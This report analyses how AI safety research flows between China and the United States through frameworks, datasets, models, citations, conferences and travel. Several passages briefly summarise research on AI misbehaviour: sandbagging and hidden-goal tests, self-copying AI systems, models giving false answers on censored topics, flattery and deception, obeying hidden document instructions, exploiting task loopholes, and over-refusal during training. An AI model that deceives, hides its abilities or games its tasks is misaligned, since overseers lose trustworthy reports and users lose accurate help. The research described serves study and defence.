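The original is almost two years older, and the resemblance isn't in dispute. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, describes it as resembling frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. The technical report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in its opening lines, but only as contributors to a conversation about frontier risk, which is weak evidence of influence. Its vocabulary is stronger evidence. The report tests for "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and for a hidden "mesa-objective", a term from Western alignment theory for a goal that a system acquires in training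 and that its developers didn't intend. Shanghai AI Lab ran some of the tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Warning levels and traffic-light zones are weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because risk managers have long used both.

The most important change is that publishing the Shanghai framework commits no company to anything, because it is a guideline for developers in general. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents describe what those companies will do with their own models. The Shanghai framework also invokes Shanghai AI Lab's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. The lab's web page about the project, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists accidents in critical infrastructure and mismatches between AI and social institutions as risks alongside misuse and loss of control. The lab has kept developing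 the tests, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 harder hacking scenarios and a system that patches weaknesses automatically.

A more distinctly local adaptation followed in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reworks the Shanghai framework for open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers release. Many of the Shanghai framework's measures depend on the developer restricting access, monitoring use or withdrawing the model, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. The paper identifies these measures at each stage of the framework and proposes substitutes. For example, it proposes that developers of open-weight models act on warning signs at a lower level of capability, because they can't add safeguards later. It also considers how well society could withstand misuse.

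Three of the document's eight contributors work for Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. The document is therefore the best evidence here that a frontier framework has reached a Chinese company, but it doesn't show that Z.AI follows the guideline. Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their own frameworks, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none had kept its commitments.

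### What company labs disclose

University papers are a poor guide to how companies train the models that millions of people use. A company's technical report can supply the missing evidence if it names an alignment method, credits a source and describes the steps. But companies decide how much to include, and they have commercial reasons to leave things out.

Published safety tests are also rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the results:

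| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These figures count only published testing. A company may have tested any of the 813 models in private, so the true testing rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. Some unpublished testing is almost certain, because the Chinese standard described earlier requires developers to test for 31 risks. According to Cognitive Revolution, a provincial regulator reviews a new AI service before the national one does, and companies deal with the national regulator every week and sometimes every day. A company can therefore satisfy its regulator without publishing anything. Labenz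 guesses that both sides regard standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

Counting releases also makes disclosure look rarer than counting companies does. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, 857 in total, and many are probably different sizes or minor updates of one model. If a company publishes test results only for its flagship, the smaller versions still count as undisclosed. According to Cognitive Revolution, five in ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. Neither figure supports a comparison with the United States unless someone counts American releases by the same rules.

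Because these reports are missing, an analyst tracing methods can't tell whether a company uses Safe RLHF, a written constitution or something else. Having the weights doesn't solve the problem, because most such releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the model, as Tse and colleagues point out. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, as Concordia AI's public monitor does for 47 frontier models across five kinds of risk, but several training methods can produce the same polite refusal. A developer could even get it by training on answers from an American model, without adopting any alignment method.

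An analyst surveying company reports should sort them into at least three categories: those that credit an outside method, those that describe a different method, and those that don't describe alignment training. Counting the last group as not borrowing would make a company that discloses little look as if it had developed its methods independently.

### Borrowing or independent discovery

Researchers can also develop similar methods without knowing of each other's work. The talk on removable dangerous capabilities that Labenz saw in Shanghai in July 2026 is a difficult case. Its title referred to isolating hazardous capabilities in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each piece of text.

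It resembles GRAM, an American method from AE Studio and Anthropic. The GRAM paper came out in the same month as the talk, so the Chinese team could hardly have built a project on it unless they had seen an earlier version. But GRAM develops other researchers' work on gradient routing, which blocks some of the updates to a model's parameters during training so that what the model learns from selected examples ends up in a chosen part of the network. The gradient routing paper came out in October 2024, 21 months before the talk, so the Chinese team had time to read it.

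There are three possible explanations. The Chinese team may have learned of the GRAM project before its publication, both teams may have started from gradient routing, or the Chinese team may have worked out the idea independently. Labenz favours the last, which is plausible because a developer that releases its weights has an obvious reason to want dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. The second is at least as plausible, since Chinese researchers follow Western safety work closely. It would still be a flow from West to East, but from gradient routing rather than GRAM.

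Without a published text of the talk, nobody can check whether the team cites gradient routing or how they get the hazardous knowledge into particular experts. Getting it there is the hard part of the method and the best place to look for a shared procedure. Dated code or an early draft could establish when the work began, and someone could ask the speaker. Until then, the case should count as undetermined.

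Even when two papers obviously resemble each other, an analyst has to check their dates before calling one a borrowing. Labenz pairs several Chinese papers with Western counterparts, including a December 2024 paper on AI systems that copy themselves, which resembles work by the American group Palisade Research. If Palisade's work didn't come first, any influence would have run from China to the United States.

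## Measuring what flows from China to the United States

American researchers cite little Chinese work. In the NeurIPS sample described earlier, 9% of their citations went to Chinese papers. But many of them use Chinese open-weight models, datasets, and training algorithms. Citation counts barely reflect this use, because a team that runs every experiment on a Chinese model may cite it once, the same as a paper the team only skimmed.

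### A safety method built from Chinese parts

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small model to think about whether a request is dangerous before answering it. The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected four responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning, and briefly trained the Qwen model on about 3,600 of these responses. The responses didn't have to be safe, because at this stage the model only had to learn what reasoning about a request looks like. The researchers then used GRPO, a training algorithm from DeepSeek, to teach it which conclusions to reach.

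The finished model balanced safety against needless refusals better than Llama models several times its size. Training took five to ten hours on four graphics cards, which a university lab can afford.

Kim and colleagues' paper lists at least 74 references, four of which credit the Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO. In a citation count, these Chinese materials would therefore make up about 5% of the paper's sources, although they supplied the base model, the first round of training data and the algorithm. Kim and colleagues also used American materials, including harmful prompts from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

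Openness helps explain why Kim and colleagues modelled their process on those behind the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5. They mention earlier proprietary work that trained models to reason about safety but kept the details secret.

### How GRPO scores an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. The training algorithm has to work out whether an answer was better or worse than the model usually manages. Many algorithms train a second network, called a value function, to predict the usual reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each with the group. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the calculation, which in simplified notation is:

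A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Kim and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt. For harmful prompts, a moderation tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. Suppose six of the eight answers are safe and earn 1, while two have a highest harm score of 0.8 and earn 0.2. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so each safe answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each harmful one about −1.73.

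If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen in safety training because a model can get the maximum reward on harmful prompts by refusing everything. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off, the responses became short, and the model began refusing harmless prompts too. They solved this by adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

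This is a clear case of borrowing by the tests used earlier for Western methods. Kim and colleagues name their source, follow its procedure and adapt the rewards to their own problem. *InvThink* (2025) applies GRPO to a different safety method, in which a model first reasons about how its answer could cause harm. One version subtracts 0.3 from the reward whenever the model refuses a safe request.

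GRPO, however, did not come from safety research. *InvThink* credits it to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues and recommends it partly for its success in mathematical reasoning. Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 did not come from safety research either, since they are general-purpose models. An analyst who counts all three as flows will find that American safety research depends on China a good deal, but much less if the count includes only the products of Chinese safety research. Both totals are worth reporting, but they need separate labels.

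Searching the methods sections of American papers for "GRPO" would give a rough count of how many use it. That count will become less complete as researchers stop citing the algorithm because it is standard, or adopt modified versions under other names.

### Counting papers that name a model

The WIRED analysis that identified the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS 2025 also counted papers that involved particular models. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 papers from US authors.

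These counts do not establish that more flowed from the United States to China than the other way, because joint papers have authors in both countries and could appear in both counts. If 15% of the 141 joint papers used Qwen, they would account for 21 of the 60-odd papers, and the Qwen users may have been the co-authors in China. The counts are also out of date, since they cover papers submitted in May 2025 and Llama has lost ground since then.

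A model's name in a paper is weak evidence that the research used the model. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models and found possible matches in 339,787. Some of these names had other meanings, such as "llama" for the animal or "solar" in reference to sunlight. Of the papers that named a language model, about one in five only mentioned it, for example when describing other people's research. Dunivin also removed statements in which authors disclosed that AI had helped them write the paper or search the literature. These exclusions left 167,451 papers, about half of the original matches.

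Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from those that use several. A researcher comparing ten models will include Qwen because it is popular, whereas one who uses only Qwen has chosen it over the alternatives. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several families and 22.0% of papers that used one. The figures for Llama were 41.3% and 8.6%.

For papers that used a single family, Dunivin estimated how likely the authors were to choose a Chinese open-weight model, after adjusting for research field and publication date:

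| First or last author's link to China | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Has a Chinese name but works elsewhere | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No link found | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The bottom row comes closest to measuring what reaches the United States, but it covers the rest of the world and all of science. The middle row must also include many American papers. Its result could mean that researchers with ties to China bring Chinese models into labs abroad, but names don't reliably show where people have lived or studied.

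All three figures for 2026 may be too low. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of that year's papers that relied on Qwen alone. Open-weight models account for 44.0% of all 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, but only 35.8% of those with a known country, so papers without a known country used open models more often than the rest.

Download counts are much larger. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, and American models had 723 million.

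These figures group downloads by the country of the model's developer, not the downloader's location, so a Qwen download in Shanghai counts the same as one in Boston. Every request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model each night therefore adds 30 a month, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the total.

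Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are modified versions of existing models that people train and upload. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Derivatives could give a better measure of flows into the United States, because each has a named uploader and usually a tag identifying its base model. An analyst could select the accounts of American universities, companies and safety organisations and see which base models they chose. This would miss researchers who never upload their modified models.

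American companies' use of Chinese models is mostly hidden from the public. Maxwell, citing Reuters, reports that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Officials at the US Treasury and the White House have discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a requirement would create the first systematic record of this use, although some companies might stop using the models to avoid having to disclose them.

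### What the open weights made possible

Some safety researchers use Chinese models to study dishonesty because Chinese developers, unlike American ones, train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects. The models sometimes give correct answers anyway, so they evidently contain the information. Earlier researchers usually had to train a model to lie before they could test ways of detecting lies, and such artificial lies may be unusually easy to spot.

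*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used two Qwen3 models as its testbed. Its authors include researchers at Harvard and Anthropic and in Poland and France, so it counts as an American paper under whole counting. The team generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. To check the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the responses of an uncensored OpenAI model.

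Several of their methods need direct access to the model:

- fine-tuning it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects;
- adding a signal associated with truthfulness to its internal activity while it answers;
- training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect false answers from that activity;
- removing the internal pattern associated with refusing a request.

Casademunt and colleagues also had the models continue plain text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. This was among the most effective ways to get truthful answers, along with fine-tuning and showing the model examples of truthful answers. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was false detected lies nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. No method eliminated false answers. The results don't show how often Qwen gives false answers about politics, because the researchers selected questions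 that it answered badly.

The researchers considered a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but dropped it because it gave false answers much less often than the original DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama on R1's output, and the Llama base may explain the difference. A search by model name would count it for both countries because its name includes both "DeepSeek" and "Llama".

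Other studies use a Chinese model when several models would do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten faults, such as flattery and deception. The work came from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-2B on three of the ten faults: flattery, obeying instructions hidden in documents, and exploiting loopholes in a task. They used American models for the other seven. For each fault they chose whichever suitable model had the most room to improve, so they picked Qwen for its weaknesses.

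This work also required open weights, because the agents had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to retrain a model with each method, and then handed the new weights to a separate program for scoring. But if Alibaba had never released Qwen, Chen and colleagues could probably have run the small experiments on American models alone. For a larger run, they used two Chinese models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 12 agents working on each for a week.

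The same study may use a Chinese safety benchmark. To check that the methods for reducing deception worked on unfamiliar questions, Chen and colleagues used DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents never saw. Its name and year match a Chinese benchmark that Cognitive Revolution lists as a counterpart to work by Apollo Research, a Western safety organisation. If they are the same benchmark, Chinese researchers may have taken up a Western research topic and produced a test that an American lab then used. Benchmark names are often reused, so an analyst would need to check the full reference before counting it.

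An analyst counting these flows should record whether each Chinese material was the subject of the study, the starting point for training, a source of data, a judge of other models' answers, or one entry in a comparison. The analyst should also note whether the researchers needed that particular material. The conference dataset of 2,328 safety papers would be a good source once someone had added affiliations and set joint papers aside. If 30% of a random sample of 200 American papers used a Chinese model, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

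### The BeaverTails dataset

BeaverTails would be a better example of a flow of safety research, because Peking University researchers built it for such research. It is a companion to Safe RLHF and likewise separates judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harmlessness. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses BeaverTails to study how models stay safe during further training. According to that paper, the dataset has 333,963 question-answer pairs labelled in 14 categories of harm, plus 700 prompts for testing.

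*AprielGuard* (2025) lists both BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF data among its datasets.

Neither example shows that Americans use BeaverTails, because a paper in English could come from anywhere. Counting American use would require checking the author affiliations on each paper that uses the dataset.

Safe RLHF builds on work from Anthropic and Stanford, so some of what American users would receive from it originated in the United States. An analyst who traces only the last step would credit all of it to China.

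### Chinese safety work in English

Chinese groups post much of their frontier safety research in English, so Americans can read it without translation. Government reports, standards and company announcements are harder to follow, and a few newsletters specialise in covering them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* presents a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that tested how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handled programming tasks. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Ding often translates *anquan* as "safety/security", which keeps both meanings of the word.

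The issue also shows how much can depend on one reader. In an earlier issue, Ding had concluded that CAICT's tests were becoming narrower and focusing on factual errors. Ding had missed the programming tests and now corrects the mistake. Anyone who relied on the earlier issue would have misunderstood what CAICT was testing.

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme risks, publishes the China AI Bulletin every two weeks. The bulletin covers technical safety papers, regulation and company news. Concordia AI publishes its own newsletter, its annual report and its comparison of 47 models in English.

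Issues and translated pages are easy to count but measure only supply. Subscriber numbers would be a better measure of demand, and references in American policy papers would be better still. The flow also depends on who selects the material. ChinAI's readers voted for the CAICT item, and the other two publishers want the two countries to cooperate on safety, so a Chinese paper about such cooperation may have a better chance of reaching American readers.

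Concordia AI also presents this work in person. In October 2026, it gave a briefing at OpenAI on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, relaying Politico, reports that the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

Kwan Yee Ng, one of the presenters, said that American researchers were especially interested in whether China would slow down its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Neither question is about research methods, so by this account much of what the Americans wanted from the visit was information about Chinese intentions, which would probably never appear in a technical paper's references.

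### Is American attention weaker?

Labenz's visit to China in July 2026 produced evidence that the two sides pay unequal attention to each other. One large Chinese technology company has its AI agent report daily on American safety discussions. Labenz found no English coverage of the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, and the producers of Cognitive Revolution, who searched in both languages, found only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese.

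This is one visitor's account of an unnamed company, so nobody can check how the agent works or whether anyone reads its reports. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a company's private monitoring against public news coverage. An American lab could have a similar agent for Chinese research without Labenz knowing. The China AI Bulletin does comparable work in public, though only every two weeks. Chinese attention also has gaps. The professor who was surprised to hear about p(doom) told Labenz that colleagues didn't really read "AI 2027", because it was too political.

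A fairer test would compare similar events in both countries. An analyst could choose ten safety centres that opened in each country in the same period, selecting them by size before looking at any coverage, and count the independent articles about each in the other country's language within a month of its opening. The analyst could do the same for research papers and model releases. If Chinese outlets covered most of the American openings and American outlets covered almost none of the Chinese ones, Labenz's impression would have much stronger support.

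## Conferences and the movement of researchers

Conferences let people question a paper's authors and offer them jobs, which an online archive doesn't. ByteDance was a leading sponsor of NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego and ran a recruiting booth there, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. Peer review also brings the two communities into contact before a paper is published. NeurIPS had nearly 22,000 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions that year, so many Americans must have commented on unpublished Chinese work, and many Chinese researchers on unpublished American work. The conference doesn't publish the reviewers' countries.

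Analysts can count accepted papers by country, authors who attend, or safety workshops with organisers from both countries. Accepted papers are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence of contact, because most of a paper's authors may not attend.

### Each country's share of the authors

The longest series on conference authors covers NeurIPS and began at MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued it in September 2026 with more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. It uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

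| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The figures for 2022 are somewhat uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang, who also work at Carnegie, put the American share that year at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%. Two accounts of the same study differ by four points, which is a reason to ignore small changes, but China's rise since 2019 is far too large for such differences to explain.

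These are shares of authors, which can differ from shares of papers if teams are larger in one country. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports an analysis by AI World, which maps the AI industry, that found China also passed the United States in papers at NeurIPS 2025. AI World ranked Tsinghua University first among institutions, while Carnegie ranked Peking University first. Carnegie counted 5,823 papers in total, but the conference's fact sheet lists 5,290, the total WIRED also used when it counted joint papers. Carnegie's figure probably includes smaller tracks, such as the one for datasets.

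According to the headline of 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), Chinese papers dominated the July conference, and Tsinghua and Peking University led the world. The dataset that covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could provide national shares for safety papers alone if someone added affiliations. Until then, the 41% figure is not a sound estimate for safety research, because ETO found Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole.

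Carnegie reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. These totals match the gap between where the sampled authors took their first degrees and where they work now, so they include many people who moved years ago, not just those who moved in 2025. In a sample of more than 10,000, 57% took their first degrees in China and 41% work there now, a gap of 16 percentage points.

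### Researchers who stayed in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang used the 2019 sample to find out whether Chinese researchers in the United States were returning to China. MacroPolo's parent, the Paulson Institute, had drawn 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019 at random and looked up all 675 authors. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang used personal websites, LinkedIn and similar sources to find where those 100 were in 2025.

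Of the 100 researchers in the sample, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs. Given the sample size, the true proportion who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, which is consistent with the traditional stay rate of around 90% for Chinese students who earn American doctorates.

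The study defined the group by where researchers went to college, so it excludes someone born in China who went to college in Ohio but could include a foreigner who studied in Beijing. It classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing could have been at an "American institution" in both years without ever living in the United States.

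The 100 researchers in the follow-up were 15% of the 2019 sample. If a tenth of them moved to China, about 1.5% of all authors would shift from American to Chinese affiliations, but China's share rose by 30 points. Returning researchers from this generation therefore explain very little of the change. Most of it must come from people who studied in China and stayed, which fits the rise from 37% to 69% in the table's last row.

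Counts by affiliation also don't show how much of the American total comes from people educated in China. In 2025, about 18% of all NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China but worked elsewhere. If they all worked in the United States, they would make up about half of the authors based there.

The few who return can have a large effect that paper counts would barely reflect. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that American companies now build on.

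The sample can't show what younger researchers are doing, since everyone in it had published by 2019. Carnegie attributes the growing number of researchers who remain in China to better jobs there and tighter American visa rules. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find. Fewer arrivals could eventually reduce joint research even if everyone already in the United States stays, because people who have moved between the countries produce so much of it.

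### Who gets into the room

Another conference shows how far apart authorship and attendance can be. IJCAI, a general AI conference, met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. The Chinese technology site Leiphone published the organisers' figures in 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*:

| Stage | Chinese number | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | more than 4,000 | more than 60% |
| Papers accepted | 541 | about 55% |
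| People registered | 669 | 26% |
| People present | unknown | unknown |

The 55% is an estimate from the article's breakdown by subject, in which the four largest subjects have 443 papers, or 44.7% of the total.

China had about 1.2 registrations for each accepted paper, while the rest of the world had about four. Conferences usually require at least one author to register for each paper, so many Chinese teams seem to have registered little more than the minimum. Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer than 669 Chinese participants. An Bo, a deputy chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the shortfall to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. Neither said how many visas were refused, and cost or work may have kept others at home. Whatever the reasons, using accepted papers to measure contact at this conference would have overstated it several times over.

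American visa requirements also keep some researchers away. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter for its article *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time it takes to apply for a visa. Roudi would accept moving conferences out of the United States if that made them more inclusive. The Bremen case suggests that researchers may also have trouble getting visas for conferences held elsewhere.

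NeurIPS has responded by adding sites. In 2025 it met in San Diego and Mexico City, though San Diego had 55 of the 63 workshops. In 2026 the main conference is in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris that run until the 13th, according to its August newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). The NeurIPS registration guide lists fair access for participants worldwide as the organisers' primary goal.

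More people can attend this way, but fewer of them may meet. Suppose 70% of Chinese participants go to Sydney, 20% to Paris and 10% to Atlanta, while 25% of Americans go to Sydney, 10% to Paris and 65% to Atlanta. The chance that a randomly chosen Chinese participant and a randomly chosen American are in the same city is:

0.70 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.26

It would be 1 at a single site. These percentages are invented, but the organisers have assigned every paper to a location and could publish the real ones. Without them, contact between the two countries could fall unnoticed while total attendance rose.

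### Safety workshops

Workshops are small meetings on one subject that researchers propose and run themselves, so they are a closer measure of contact within the safety field than the main conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this year, 48 of them in Sydney. The Sydney workshops include "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", "Who Verifies the Agents?" and "Interpretability as a Science". One workshop in Paris is on the security of language models.

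The official workshop list doesn't name organisers, and nobody seems to have published a count of safety workshops by country. An analyst could make one in a day or two, because each workshop has its own website. They would identify the safety workshops from their descriptions, record each organiser's affiliation, and count, for each country, the workshops with at least one organiser affiliated there.

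A count of AI safety workshops with both American and Chinese organisers would need a baseline. NeurIPS allows up to eight organisers per workshop. If 30% of all organisers were American and 15% Chinese, random teams of eight would include both countries about 68% of the time. If only half of the safety workshops had organisers from both countries, that would be less mixing than chance predicts. The analyst should also record who speaks, since organisers may plan a workshop without meeting in person.

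### The 2026 dispute over American sanctions

In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers several kinds of restriction and lists Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

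Chinese organizations reacted within days. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computer scientists, issued a statement, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted. The CCF asked Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use to evaluate staff.

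On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large official body for scientists, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also stopped recognising papers from the conference as representative achievements in applications for its own projects, though it would still acknowledge a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated the paper fairly.

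NeurIPS backed down the same day. In an apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the link had covered far more restrictions than the law obliged it to follow. The organisers changed the link and rewrote the policy. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the ban applies only to "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations under the strictest American sanctions, and to anyone affiliated with them. Institutions that the government labels "Non-SDN" may submit, so Huawei and SenseTime are eligible again.

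News reports that NeurIPS banned Chinese companies are accurate only for four days in March, when the wider rule was in force. The submission deadline was in May, so that rule never excluded a paper. Any effect on the conference must have come from the reaction to the rule.

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role in the review process, told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. Other Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews. Some people outside China had also joined the boycott. On 26 March, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, but welcomed the correction a day later.

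Nobody has published the number of Chinese submissions to NeurIPS 2026, so the size of the boycott is unknown. Submissions to IJCAI give some reason to expect a small effect. Chinese researchers submitted more than 4,000 papers even though the CCF had recently lowered the conference from its A class to its B class. Leiphone says that submissions rose and concludes that people overestimate the influence of CCF ratings. This evidence is limited, because Leiphone gives no figure for 2025 and a lower rating is a milder signal than a public call for a boycott.

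Some Chinese researchers still take part in NeurIPS. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. A 网易 headline, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), describes Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

A good test would compare NeurIPS with a conference that the dispute could not have affected, such as ICML, where papers are normally due in January, two months before the handbook came out. If China's share of accepted papers rose by four points at ICML between 2025 and 2026 but stayed level at NeurIPS, the boycott would be a likely cause of the difference. The comparison could still fail to detect a boycott by researchers whose papers would have been rejected anyway. It would also not show the loss of Chinese reviewers, which could reduce contact without changing the number of papers.

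### China's limits on travel

Chinese researchers may also need permission from their own government to attend. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get official approval before going abroad if the authorities consider them strategically important. Beijing already had such rules for other groups, including university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies.

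The controls widened in September. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told some founders and executives in AI and computer chips that their spouses and children also needed approval, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026). New national rules on leaving and entering the country took effect the same month. They bar citizens from going abroad if officials consider them a potential threat to the security of the country's technology, and people who return after harming national security abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years. Reuters reported these rules in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

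The national rules are public, but the evidence for the approval system comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Several other outlets, including Fortune, repeated the story without adding sources of their own, so their coverage doesn't corroborate it. It is also unclear how many people need approval and how often officials refuse it.

Even a small list could matter a good deal for safety, because the people on it train China's most capable models and are the ones American safety researchers would most need to reach. A company can still send a junior co-author to present its paper, which would leave the counts of papers, registrations and attendance unchanged. The seniority of the company researchers who appear in person would be a better indicator. An analyst could take the leading authors on the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot and check how many spoke at conferences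 abroad in the year before May 2026 and in the year after. The analyst would need a few dozen names to see a change, because some researchers speak abroad only once every few years.

### Meetings in China

If Chinese researchers find it harder to travel abroad, more of the contact may have to take place in China. CAST is redirecting its NeurIPS travel money to domestic conferences and to international ones it considers respectful of Chinese scholars. According to The Wire China, CAST and other national bodies have also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive.

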